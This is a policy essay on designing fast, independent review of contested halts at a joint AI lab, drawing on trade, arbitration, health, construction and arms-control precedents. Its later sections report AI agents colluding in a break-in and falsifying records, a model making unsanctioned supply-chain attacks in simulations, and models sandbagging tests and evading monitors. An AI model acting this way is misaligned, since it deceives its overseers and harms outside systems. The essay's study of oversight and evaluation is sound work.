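The usual remedy is an appointing authority, a person or institution that the treaty names to fill empty seats. In the poultry dispute, the customs union declined to name its panelist. The EU asked the chair of the agreement's joint committee to name one, and the customs union named someone three days later. When the two sides could not agree on who should lead the panel, the committee's chair drew a name by lot within about a week of being asked.

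Much of the delay in that dispute came from outside the selection process. The two sides suspended proceedings in April 2020 because of COVID-19, and the EU did not try to restart them until November. The two sides had identified all three panelists by early March 2021 but did not formally constitute the panel until late November that year. The account of the customs union's stalling comes from the EU, its opponent.

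Falls thinks long delays under agreements like this one happen mainly because complaining governments are reluctant to call on the appointing authority. They may hope to settle, or may not want to seem aggressive. In a seven-day procedure, the appointment should therefore start automatically when a member contests a halt. The members could keep negotiating while the panel began its work.

The speed of appointment also depends on who makes it. Some agreements leave it to a committee chair who alternates between the two governments, so the accused government can block an appointment by doing nothing while it holds the chair. The agreement between the EU and Japan avoids this by letting the complaining side's co-chair draw the names by lot. Other agreements name the WTO's Director-General, who must fill the seats on a WTO panel within ten days of a request (Cato Institute, 2019). But by 2022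 no Director-General had appointed a panelist under a regional agreement, so it was unclear whether one would.

Falls prefers the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body in The Hague that has handled more than 800 appointment requests since 1981. The Secretary-General would have no particular knowledge of AI but would not need it to draw three names from a roster of technical experts. A joint lab would also want a substitute in case the first authority failed to act, as a large Asia-Pacific trade agreement provides.

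### Arbitrators within a day

The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which settles disputes between athletes and sports bodies, has set up a temporary division at every Olympic Games since 1996, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Milano Cortina 2026 Winter Olympics*. Although it is called an ad hoc division, it uses a roster of arbitrators, which CAS publishes before the Games. Under the rules in CAS's *Ad hoc division*, everyone on the roster must attend the Games and be available at any time.

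When an application arrives, the division's president picks three people from the list, or one if that seems better. The athlete and the sports body don't choose the arbitrators, though either can challenge an arbitrator's independence. The panel normally calls a hearing at very short notice, and both sides must bring all their evidence and witnesses. It must decide within 24 hours of the application's filing, unless the president grants more time in an exceptional case. It can announce the result before giving its reasons.

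The division can do this because it has paid to have people waiting, and because many of its disputes depend on only a few facts, such as whether an athlete met an entry rule. All its arbitrators must have legal training. They may appoint an outside expert, but on the morning of a race they have very little time to hear one.

Under the sports rules, if a case is too hard to decide in a day, the panel can rule on part of the dispute and send the rest to the court's regular procedure, with a temporary order in the meantime. The same arbitrators stay on the case, so they can use what they have already learned. A panel on halts should likewise keep its members for any fuller review after day 7.

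Emergency arbitrators do similar work in business disputes. Companies often agree to take their disputes to arbitrators, private judges whose decisions bind them, but forming a full tribunal takes weeks or months. Until then, an emergency arbitrator can order one side to do something or not do it, for example to stop using a trademark.

The SCC Arbitration Institute in Stockholm aims to appoint an emergency arbitrator within 24 hours, and its staff monitor a special email address on evenings and weekends. The arbitrator then has five days to decide. The 24 hours start only once the application is complete and the applicant has paid, according to the institute's *Emergency arbitrator*. Its *Statistics 2019* (2024) shows that the institute met the 24-hour target in all eight cases in 2019 and that decisions took 6.25 days on average.

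Lowther and Hummelmose (2026) report in *SCC Practice Note* that eight of the ten decisions made in 2023–2025 met the five-day limit, and that the ten took an average of 5.3 days. In 2019–2022, only 54 percent had met the limit. Lowther works for the institute, and ten cases is a small sample, but appointment and decision together would usually have fitted into the seven days that Members A and B want. Full arbitrations at the same institute took an average of 13.6 months to produce an award in 2025.

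The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation based in Paris, allows more time. Under its current rules, in force since 1 June 2026, the president of its arbitration court appoints an emergency arbitrator "normally within 2 days" (ICC, 2026). The arbitrator must issue an order within 15 days of receiving the file, though the president can extend this deadline. ICC's *Emergency Arbitrator Proceedings* (2019) examined the first 80 applications, which produced 70 decisions. Of these, 33 met the 15-day limit, another 32 came within the next four days, and the slowest took 30 days.

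A joint lab founded by treaty could not adopt the ICC's emergency procedure, which excludes arbitration agreements that arise from a treaty. Its members would have to write their own version. They should copy a provision that lets an arbitrator issue a preliminary order before the other side has heard of the case, so that nobody can defeat the order's purpose. In a contested halt, such an order could require the lab to preserve the checkpoint and training logs on day 0.

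### Scientists on call

The emergency committees of the World Health Organization (WHO) are closer to what a joint lab would need, because their members are scientists and doctors. Under the International Health Regulations, the treaty on outbreaks that cross borders, the WHO's Director-General keeps a roster of experts, and each member state may add one person to it. When an outbreak looks serious, the Director-General picks a committee from the roster and from WHO's other advisory panels. The committee advises the Director-General, who decides whether the outbreak is an international emergency.

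The committee on swine flu first met on 25 April 2009, a day after WHO published its first notice about the outbreaks in Mexico and the United States. WHO declared an emergency the same day. The committee on Ebola in West Africa did not meet until August 2014, more than four months after Guinea's outbreak became public. The roster existed in both cases, and the delay in 2014 came from WHO's failure to call a meeting.

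A quick meeting may not produce an answer. The WHO emergency committee on COVID-19 met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split almost evenly. The same experts met again on 30 January, when there was more evidence of spread outside China, and advised declaring an emergency. A panel reviewing a stopped run would have to run more tests to get new evidence, because a stored checkpoint produces none on its own.

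### Construction dispute boards

Construction offers the closest direct comparison of standing and ad hoc panels, because the International Federation of Consulting Engineers (FIDIC) has used both in otherwise similar contracts. FIDIC publishes standard contracts for large projects such as dams and power stations. These contracts provide for a dispute board of one or three people, usually engineers or construction lawyers, who decide disputes between the client and the contractor while the work continues.

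In the 1999 edition's Red Book, for works that the client designs, the parties appointed a standing board near the start of the contract. In the Yellow Book, for plant that the contractor designs, and the Silver Book, for projects delivered ready to operate, they appointed a board only after one of them announced a dispute, and had 28 days to do so.

Either kind of board then had 84 days to decide, so on paper the standing board saved 28 days out of 112, or a quarter of the total. Its decision was binding at once, even if one side planned to challenge it in arbitration. Immediately binding decisions would suit a joint lab, where a finding that had no effect until the last appeal ended would be worthless.

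The ad hoc boards could take much longer than 28 days to form. If the parties could not agree on members, the president of FIDIC, or whoever the parties had named instead, could choose for them. But each member needed a signed agreement with both parties, and a reluctant party could refuse to sign. In 2014 Switzerland's highest court let a contractor go straight to arbitration because the board it had requested was still not operating more than a year later.

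The 2017 edition made standing boards the norm in all three books and renamed them Dispute Avoidance/Adjudication Boards. It also closed the signature loophole by treating the parties as having signed the agreement if the appointing official chooses a board member. A joint lab should settle its panelists' contracts, fees and confidentiality terms in the same way, since one of the lab's members could otherwise block a panel by arguing over them.

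Judging by the boards' new name, FIDIC made the change mainly to help parties avoid disputes. A standing board visits the site regularly, usually at least every 140 days, and reads progress reports in between. If both parties ask, it can help them informally before a disagreement becomes a formal dispute. An ad hoc board arrives after the two sides have hired lawyers and hardened their positions, and it has to reconstruct events that a standing board might have seen for itself.

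The drawback of a standing board is that it charges a retainer even if nobody ever disagrees, so some clients delete the clause or put off the appointment until a dispute arises. An ad hoc board made more sense for plant contracts, where much of the work happens in factories and there may be little to see on site for months. A frontier training run changes every day, so there is a stronger case for paying people to follow it.

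Supporters usually cite figures from the Dispute Resolution Board Foundation, which promotes the boards and some of whose members serve on them. It has reported that a large majority of disputes referred to boards never reach arbitration or court, and that a board typically costs well under 1 percent of the price of construction. These figures are encouraging but do not measure how many disputes the boards prevented. Clients who pay for a standing board may also be better organised, or more willing to compromise, than those who don't.

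Under British construction law, an ad hoc decision-maker can be faster than either kind of FIDIC board. Since 1998, a party to most construction contracts has been able to demand an adjudicator at any time. The contract must include a timetable for appointing one within seven days, and the adjudicator normally has 28 days to decide. This is fast because an outside body can make the appointment and because the law accepts a less thorough decision, which a court or arbitrator can correct later. Resolving a disputed training halt this way would still take five weeks. Most construction disputes are also about money, which one side can pay back if the decision is corrected.

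### Inspectors on a clock

Two arms-control treaties set deadlines in hours for sending experts into a country that may not want them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of another, and the treaty's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty would instead require consensus to start an inspection. The Convention's rule is much better for a joint lab, because a review would go ahead unless a large majority thought the complaint was frivolous.

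The convention also requires governments to object to inspectors ahead of time. They receive a list of proposed inspectors and can reject any of them, but they cannot remove a listed person from the team once they have notice of an inspection. The host government may argue about the boundary of the site, but it must let the team inside within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country. The team then has 84 hours to inspect, unless the host agrees to more. The two limits add up to eight days, and the final report can take another month.

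Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the council has 96 hours to approve an inspection, which requires the votes of at least 30 of its 51 members, and inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. They could then stay for 60 days, or up to 130 with an extension. The drafters evidently thought governments could send people in less than a week but might need months to find evidence of an underground explosion.

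No government used the chemical weapons procedure in the convention's first 25 years. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, so its inspectors have only held exercises, including a large one in Jordan in 2014. Governments were willing to promise these deadlines, but nobody knows whether a hostile host would meet them.

### Why a fast appointment may not give a fast answer

Emergency arbitrators can decide in five days partly because they do not have to establish the truth. They usually ask whether the applicant's case is plausible, the matter urgent and the order proportionate, and whether the applicant would otherwise suffer harm that money could not later repair. In one of the Stockholm cases, a company had bought a business and accused its former owner of competing with it. The arbitrator found a breach likely and said that a full examination neither could nor should take place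 in emergency proceedings.

The ICC's emergency arbitrators also do little technical fact-finding. In the first 80 applications, the parties filed expert reports in only three cases and witness statements in 18. ICC notes that many applicants wanted only to keep things as they were until a full tribunal could hear the case, so the orders did not depend on extensive factual claims. The full tribunal can reject all of the emergency arbitrator's findings. Member B, by contrast, wants to know within a week whether a particular test was sound.

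Even when a dispute involves no difficult science, the paperwork can be too much for one person. In a recent Stockholm case between an investor and a state, the two sides submitted 115 pages of argument, 132 factual exhibits and 90 legal exhibits before the decision. The emergency arbitrator asked for a higher fee, and the arbitration institute raised an emergency arbitrator's pay for the first time. A frontier training run could produce far more material, and much of it would make sense only to someone who already knew the lab's software.

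The member that acts first would also have a head start. ICC notes that applicants choose when to file, so they can prepare for weeks, while the other side has a few days to respond. Member A could spend a month preparing its case before it stopped the run. A panel that started from nothing on day 1 would depend on A's explanation of the test when it should be checking that explanation.

A joint lab could probably have three suitable experts appointed by the end of day 1 if it had a current roster, settled contracts and security clearances, and an outsider to choose them. It could not teach them its scoring software, the quirks of its logs and the history of earlier test failures in that time. That knowledge requires a small permanent staff who follow every run and can repeat a test on the day a halt begins. With such a staff, the panelists who judge the results could well be ad hoc.

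## Can reviewers see enough of a model to judge it in days?

Reviewers could probably decide within a week whether Member A scored its test correctly, if they had all the transcripts on the first day. Finding out what the model can really do would often take longer. In July 2026, outside investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI to study a security incident and began work there the same day. Nine days later they had only about 30 percent of the relevant records.

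### What the panel would need

To judge Member B's complaint, the panel would need the exact checkpoint that Member A tested and a few earlier ones for comparison. It would need the test itself, including the tasks, the scoring code, the tools the model could use and the number of attempts it had. It would need every transcript, because Member A could make almost any model look alarming by handing over only the ten worst. It would also need the training logs, a searchable copy of the training data, enough computing power to rerun the test, and time with the engineers who ran it.

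Some objections require much less of this than others:

| Question | What the panel needs | Access to the halted model |
|---|---|---|
| Did the scoring count failed attacks as successes? | Transcripts, scoring code and a definition of success | None |
| Had the answers leaked into the training data? | The answers, the training data and the logs | None, though trying new tasks would help |
| Can models already on sale do the same? | The test and ordinary access to those models | None |
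| Does the result hold up when repeated? | The test and computing power | Queries, with safeguards off |
| Can the model do more than it showed? | Time, better tools and better prompts | Ideally the weights |

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), divides access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, reviewers can send the model requests and read its answers, and sometimes also its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. White-box access is full access, so reviewers can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples they choose.

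Queries alone can show that a model has a dangerous ability, since one genuine success proves that it can do the task at least sometimes. They are much worse at showing that a model lacks an ability, because a refusal, a safety filter or a clumsy prompt can make a capable model look incapable. Reviewers can reduce this problem by asking for a version of the model without refusals or filters, which still counts as black-box access.

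Grey-box access makes small tests more informative. A model that answered wrongly but gave the right answer a 30 percent chance is closer to having the ability than one that gave it almost no chance, and reviewers who saw only the wrong answers could not tell the two models apart. White-box access is most useful if the panel suspects the model is holding back, because a little fine-tuning on similar tasks can bring out an ability the model did not show when asked.

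Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to a model from information about it, which includes the developer's own test results and details of the training data and safeguards. For Members A and B, information could easily matter more than access, since a reviewer with the weights but not the scoring code would have to guess how A got its result.

The paper suggests that the fullest access might suit cases where a model's release depends on the evaluation. A contested halt is at least as serious. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term, which is another reason for a joint lab's charter to list the files.

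Full access creates risks. Reviewers who can remove a model's safeguards could misuse the model or leak the method, and people who review several companies' models may carry one company's ideas to another. Charnock and colleagues think precautions from other industries can probably manage these risks.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The closest thing to a rapid outside review of a frontier lab's records is METR's investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. On 29 July, about two weeks after the attack ended, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for METR to answer. Two METR staff members and a contractor from the AI safety group Redwood Research started work at OpenAI that evening.

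METR's investigators planned to stay at OpenAI for two days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI invited them back twice because their evidence was incomplete.

| Date in 2026 | Days after the agreement | Evidence available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | 0–2 | About 80 transcripts, then 200 more; the full set of agents' messages arrived late on the last day | Draft on 1 August, with no confident conclusions |
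| 5–6 August | 7–8 | The same transcripts, with more time and explanations from staff | Longer draft on 7 August, warning that most of the relevant activity was probably missing |
| 15–16 August | 17–18 | About 1,300 transcripts, covering just over 90 percent of the activity on the agents' message board | Much revised draft on 19 August |
| 26 August | 28 | No new records | Publication, after OpenAI's comments and redactions |

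METR concluded that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The investigators themselves discovered that they were missing records. OpenAI had selected the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took a random sample of the agents' messages and looked for the transcript each one came from, but it could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 such messages and traced a quarter, which suggested a true figure of roughly 30 percent. During the last visit, METR checked 100 messages against the larger set of transcripts and found the exact source of 93 and the probable author of six more.

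A panel on halts should copy this check. Its staff could take random entries from a record that nobody had selected for them, such as a test server's log, and see whether the matching transcripts were in the files they had received. This would take a few hours and would work even if the lab's omissions were accidental.

The missing records affected the accuracy of the findings as well as their detail. The investigators learned only on the last visit that some transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified. METR put the share at about 7 percent, though all the cases it found were small experiments. It had also mistaken an agent's name in the messages for the name of a project phase. A panel ruling on day 7 would have missed the falsified entries and made the same mistake about the name.

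METR could not query the model responsible for most of the activity because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a sensible precaution, but in a joint lab it would prevent the panel from rerunning Member A's test. A halt should therefore stop the training but keep the checkpoint in a secure place where reviewers can use it.

The volume of material was also a problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. They used about $400,000 of computing in six days. OpenAI provided it free and raised their speed limit tenfold between the first visit and the last. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators took some time to notice.

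METR's AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that Sol had misled it. A panel would have a similar problem if it used the joint lab's model to read the evidence about that same model. It would do better to compare that model's answers with those of another developer's model on at least a sample of the same transcripts, although the lab would then have to run the other model on its own secure servers.

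The agreement also kept METR from investigating how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The Decoder reported METR's view that investigating such questions could take weeks or months, while a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered. A joint lab's charter should let the panel set them, since the flaw in a test might come from something that happened a month before the halt.

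OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the scope and terms of the work. METR's private version quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what was disclosed in the report. A joint lab could save several days by giving its members the full ruling first and preparing a public version afterwards.

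### Two weeks on a mathematical claim

On 16 November 2026 Anthropic privately shared new results about lattice cryptography with several cryptographers. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and problems about them underlie some encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers. Fourteen days later the cryptographers published a joint verdict in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG)'s *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

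The group was close to an ad hoc panel. News of its launch broke on 29 November, the day before it published its assessment (Otto 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). Anthropic had already chosen whom to consult, so nobody spent time on appointments.

The main result was a new method for attacking some lattice problems with a quantum computer. CIRG found that the method needed vastly more computation than earlier attacks against current US encryption standards. Even against the weakest versions, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. But if engineers scaled up the standards in a certain way, their security would grow much more slowly than experts had believed. CIRG advised organisations to keep moving to encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

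CIRG expected improvements to the attack soon but left open whether they would ever make it a practical threat. This would be a good format for a ruling on a halt. If a model could not yet help a novice build a weapon but was improving at the relevant tasks, the panel could report both facts and let the governments decide whether training should continue.

The cryptographers could work quickly because a mathematical result is complete on paper, and an expert can check it without access to the company's servers or logs. They still had to take some things on trust, including Anthropic's statement that it had found no better way for ordinary computers to attack the mainstream lattice systems. CIRG attributed that statement to Anthropic, then urged AI labs to disclose what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had made. Member B should ask for the same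 information if the lab's engineers say they looked for a dangerous ability and did not find one.

Two weeks was long enough for rumours to spread. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) wrote on 3 December that speculation over the previous ten days had made it seem "like the sky was falling". A halt at a large joint lab would be harder to keep quiet, because hundreds of staff would notice that the computers had stopped. The panel could at least announce on day 0 that it would rule by day 7.

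### A test before release

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government, often before their release. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model became public on 3 September 2026 and published its results on 28 September, at least 25 days after testing began. AISI may have told OpenAI or British officials what it had found much sooner.

AISI's red team, which looks for dangerous behaviour, examined whether Astra would attack outside targets without permission while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's cyber filters were switched off for this. Other AI models simulated the whole scenario, so nothing Astra did could reach a real computer, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the model made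 such attacks in 29.2 percent of the simulations.

AISI ran the same scenarios on two older models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and both made unsanctioned attacks less often than Astra. Without that comparison, a figure like 29.2 percent would mean little. The test could not show how often Astra would make such attacks on a real network with its filters on.

Evaluators often get less than a week to assess a model. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They describe evaluation periods ranging from no time before release to more than 20 working days. A seven-day review of a halted model would thus be normal by industry standards, but these researchers think those standards are too low.

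### What a short test can miss

A test can miss a rare ability by chance. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in every 100 attempts, a test with 50 attempts has a 60 percent chance of recording no successes. Reviewers would need about 300 attempts to reduce that chance to 5 percent. They could run the attempts in parallel, but only if the lab gave them enough computing power. For a task that takes a model many hours, 300 attempts could use a noticeable share of the lab's machines.

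More attempts do not help if the reviewers are asking in the wrong way. Models often do much better with suitable software tools, a better prompt or more time to think, and finding the right combination takes trial and error. Evaluators with more time can design tests for the particular model, find bugs in those tests and run them again. A team that has to report on day 7 may have time for only one round.

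Ordinary mistakes can also distort a result. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, reports that the company corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions 19 days after publishing them because it had configured the test wrongly. Member B would certainly object to an error like that in a dangerous-capability test. The error would weaken Member A's evidence without showing that the model was harmless, and the remedy would be to fix the test and run it again.

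A model that recognises a test can distort the result in either direction. It may fail on purpose or behave unusually well, and so look safer than it is. It may also look more dangerous than it is, by taking risks in an obvious simulation that it would avoid on a real network. Reviewers usually don't know which effect they are seeing, so they can't correct for it by adjusting the score.

The 2026 evidence on models deliberately failing tests is worrying. OpenAI found that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on tests without them noticing. Astra was also better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. These results came mostly from experiments in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so they show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. But in November OpenAI reported that Astra had quietly held back on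 some safety research tasks and that its monitors had mostly missed this (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*).

A low score on a repeat test would therefore be weak evidence against a high original score that Member A had calculated correctly. Reviewers can make a test harder to recognise by building it from the lab's ordinary work. They can also fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps. Both methods take preparation, and a permanent staff could do most of it before any dispute began.

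None of this would matter much if B disputed only the scoring. But if B claims that the model cannot do what A fears, no week-long test could prove it.

### When a government refuses to hand over evidence

WTO panels have long dealt with governments that withhold evidence. Under Article 13 of the WTO's dispute rules, as quoted in the WTO's guide to its case law, a government "should respond promptly and fully" when a panel asks for information. The word "should" makes this sound optional.

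The Appellate Body rejected that reading in Canada–Aircraft in 1999. Brazil had complained that Canada was subsidising exports of regional jets. The panel asked Canada for details of one sale's financing, and Canada refused, citing business confidentiality. The Appellate Body ruled that governments have a legal duty to answer such requests, because otherwise a panel's right to seek information would be worth very little.

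The Appellate Body also ruled that a panel may draw an adverse inference from a refusal, concluding that the missing information would have hurt the case of the government that withheld it. It regarded this as ordinary reasoning from the facts, not a punishment. The panel had declined to draw the inference against Canada, even though Canada had broken its duty to provide the information. The Appellate Body hinted that it might have decided differently, but it let the panel's decision stand, so Canada did not lose on that point.

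In US–Wheat Gluten (2000), the European Communities challenged American limits on wheat gluten imports. The United States withheld confidential business information that the panel had requested. The Appellate Body held that a refusal to provide information is an important fact, but that a panel must weigh it with all the other facts. It again did not fault the panel for declining to draw an adverse inference.

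A government that withholds evidence from a WTO panel takes a risk, though it can reasonably hope to avoid a penalty. The rule is fair to governments with honest reasons for secrecy, but it would be too vague for a dispute that has to end in a week, because Member A could not predict the consequences of refusing and might refuse anyway.

Appendix 4, which governs the WTO's expert review groups, offers a compromise. Both sides may see the information the experts receive unless it is confidential. If the government that supplied confidential information won't allow its release, it must provide a non-confidential summary. No panel has ever set up an expert review group, so nobody knows how good these summaries would be, but the government writing one could leave out details that hurt its case.

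### If Member A's evidence is secret

Suppose Member A learned of the danger from a spy, or from a biological-weapons test whose tasks it will not show to foreigners. A duty to disclose would probably fail, because no charter can force a government to expose an intelligence source. The panel could instead draw an adverse inference, treating A's refusal as a sign that its evidence was weak. But A would also refuse to disclose strong evidence, so the panel would sometimes restart a dangerous run.

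A summary would be more useful. Member B could learn from it which ability A was worried about, such as finding flaws in power station software, but could not determine whether A had scored the test correctly.

The panel could learn more by testing for the alleged ability itself. It could write its own tasks and run them on the lab's checkpoint without A disclosing how it had heard of the danger. If the test found the ability, A would not need to reveal its source. Otherwise, A would have to decide whether to show the panel more.

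A should at least let panelists with security clearance read the original evidence in a secure room. They could then tell B whether the evidence supported A's claim without revealing it. If A refused even this, the panel should give the unseen evidence no weight and rule on the rest. This is milder than an adverse inference, because the panel would not assume that A was bluffing. It would still give A a good reason to cooperate, and A would know the consequence of refusing before it ordered a halt.

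### If the lab controls the servers

The lab's engineers could hold up a review without refusing any request. They could load the wrong checkpoint, supply incomplete logs or take four days to create an account. They might do this on purpose, because they had spent a year on the training run and wanted it to continue, or they might be overworked. METR described OpenAI's staff as cooperative, but complete records still took more than two weeks to arrive.

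Drawing an adverse inference from the lab's silence would work badly here, because both members would own the lab and the inference could hurt one that had nothing to do with the delay. A duty to answer would work better, since the owners could discipline staff who ignored it, but discipline would come too late for a ruling on day 7. Reviewers could not rely on a summary written by the people whose records were in doubt.

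It would be safer if the panel had to ask for less. The lab's systems could copy every training log and test transcript to the panel's own storage as the run proceeds. They could also record a cryptographic fingerprint of each checkpoint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Reviewers could then confirm in minutes that they had the same checkpoint Member A tested.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the harder case of rival states that want to evaluate each other's models. The main difficulties they identify are confirming that the model being tested is the right one, protecting both sides' secrets, and having tests that work. Secure areas on AI chips could let the two sides run only code that both had approved, without either seeing the other's sensitive data. But they warn that existing chips may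 not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government, and that even with perfect security, the science of evaluation is too immature to verify many important properties of a model.

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Rival governments may be reluctant to let inspectors into their data centres, but the members of a joint lab would own the building and could station the panel's staff there to watch an engineer load the checkpoint. Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and protection for whistleblowers, which would help if a junior engineer knew that a log was incomplete. The draft AI treaty's technical body would test models at its own facilities or in monitored data centres. A joint lab could similarly give its panel a small group of machines that the lab's managers could not switch off.

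### Clearances and keys

An ad hoc panel would perform worst in the first few days. Government background checks for the most sensitive material commonly take months, and each member of a joint lab might insist on its own. The three people who investigated the OpenAI incident got access within hours, but they needed only a private company's permission. If Member A's evidence was a state secret, an expert who lacked clearance on day 0 would almost certainly still lack it on day 7.

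A roster would largely solve this if the members cleared everyone on it in advance and renewed the clearances before they lapsed. Clearing thirty experts would be expensive for a lab that might have one dispute a year, and each additional person who knew the lab's secrets could leak them. A standing panel of five or six would be cheaper to clear, but it might not include anyone who knew much about the particular danger.

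Standing and ad hoc panels would differ less in their access to secure facilities, because the members could build them once for any panel to use. Charnock and colleagues list measures that other industries already use, including on-site rooms for reading documents, escorts for visitors, temporary accounts that expire automatically and a liaison who coordinates the review. An ad hoc panel could use such a room from its first day. But somebody would have to maintain the room and the accounts between disputes, and an institution without permanent staff would have nobody to do that.

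Reviewers also need a right of access to the model. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, reports in September 2026 suggested that the two companies might withhold new models from AISI, and this was Anthropic's second such refusal within a month. AISI is a permanent body with experienced staff and an established record of testing these companies' models, but its permanence did not guarantee it access to new ones.

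A charter could give either kind of panel a legal right of access, but only a standing panel or a permanent staff could test whether that right worked in practice before a crisis. Every month or two, they could choose a checkpoint at random, ask for its records and time how long the lab took to produce them. If the lab took 17 days, a seven-day ruling would be impossible, and they could fix the problem while they and the lab were still on good terms.

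## Can reviewers be independent of the halting state and of the lab?

Reviewers probably can't be fully independent, because most people who know enough to judge a frontier model have worked for or taken money from an AI company or a government. A joint lab could still keep people with the worst conflicts off a particular case. The hardest conflict to avoid arises when members of a permanent panel have to review their own earlier conclusions.

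A reviewer's nationality, employer, pay and past work can each cause bias. Member A's government could pressure a panelist who is its citizen, or the panelist might be reluctant to embarrass it. A panelist whose employer competes with the joint lab might welcome a long halt. Payment can bias a reviewer who hopes the organisation under review will hire them again. Past work can cause bias even without payment or pressure, because a panelist who approved A's dangerous-capability test in March would have to admit a mistake to find it faulty in June.

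A rule that bars reviewers with one kind of tie may not exclude reviewers with another. For example, an unpaid professor from a neutral country could have designed the disputed test.

### Two experts and six hormones

The dispute over hormone-treated beef, which had blocked panels in the 1980s, was still going on twenty years later. In 1998 the WTO ruled that the European Communities (the EU's name in trade law at the time) had banned meat from cattle treated with six growth hormones without an adequate risk assessment. The United States and Canada retaliated by suspending trade concessions. The Europeans funded 17 studies and adopted a new ban in 2003, permanent for the hormone oestradiol-17β and provisional for the other five. They argued that the new ban meant the retaliation had to stop, and a WTO panel considered whether the ban had a proper scientific basis.

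The panel adopted its rules for consulting experts on 25 November 2005 and announced six names on 24 March 2006, according to the WTO Appellate Body's report, *United States* (2008). That took 119 days, the same time the avocado panel later needed. International organisations and the governments had suggested 71 people, of whom 40 were available and 35 sent their CVs and details of possible conflicts of interest. All but one of the candidates drew an objection from at least one government.

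The Europeans asked the panel to drop two of the six experts, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis. Both had served on the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which two UN agencies run to assess the safety of additives and drug residues in food. Boisseau served from 1987 to 2002 and Boobis from 1997 to 2006. Boisseau took part in JECFA's evaluations of all six hormones, and Boobis in four of them. International standards for five of the hormones rested on JECFA's work. Boisseau chaired the 1999 session that recommended acceptable daily intakes for three of the hormones, and Boobis was one of its two rapporteurs.

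The Europeans had based much of their case on the claim that JECFA's method did not suit these hormones and that its data were out of date. They said Boisseau and Boobis could not impartially judge criticism of their own reports.

The panel kept both men. It argued that people who knew JECFA's work could best explain it, that scientists are used to changing their minds, and that JECFA reached its conclusions by consensus, so those conclusions were not any one member's own. Canada added that excluding such people would significantly shrink the pool of experts.

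On appeal, the Appellate Body ruled for the Europeans. It objected to the job the panel had given the two men. It did not question their qualifications, and it expected experts to hold strong views. The panel had asked them both to explain JECFA's work and to say whether the European assessment showed a danger to health, and Boisseau had answered the second question by comparing that assessment with JECFA's. When the United States asked at the hearing whether the evidence was sufficient, Boobis replied that at JECFA "we had enough information to complete a risk assessment".

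The Appellate Body thought anyone in their position would have a "natural inclination" to favour JECFA's approach. JECFA's use of consensus did not reassure it, since people tend to identify with a conclusion they have agreed to.

Under the Appellate Body's test, a panel must not appoint an expert if there is an objective basis for "justifiable doubts" about that person's independence, even if other experts are hard to find. The Europeans therefore did not have to prove that either man was actually biased.

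The Europeans lost their arguments about money and public statements. Boobis had received funding from drug companies, but the Europeans had not shown that those companies were linked to makers of veterinary drugs or the hormones. Boisseau had spoken about the safety of some of the hormones before the French Senate in 1996, but he was discussing medical treatment, not growth promotion. His disclosure statement said only that, as a civil servant, he had no conflict of interest. The Appellate Body considered this inadequate, but his CV mentioned JECFA, so the panel had enough information to judge for itself.

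The Appellate Body found that consulting the two men had denied the Europeans a fair process. It wrote that this alone could invalidate the panel's scientific findings, then examined the other alleged errors and reversed those findings. The ruling came in October 2008, almost 31 months after the panel had picked its experts. The three governments still needed another WTO proceeding to establish whether the new ban complied with the rules.

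The ruling was sensible, though none of this shows that Boisseau and Boobis were wrong about hormones. The panel could have put all its questions about JECFA's work to JECFA itself, as it did with some of them, and asked other scientists to judge the European assessment.

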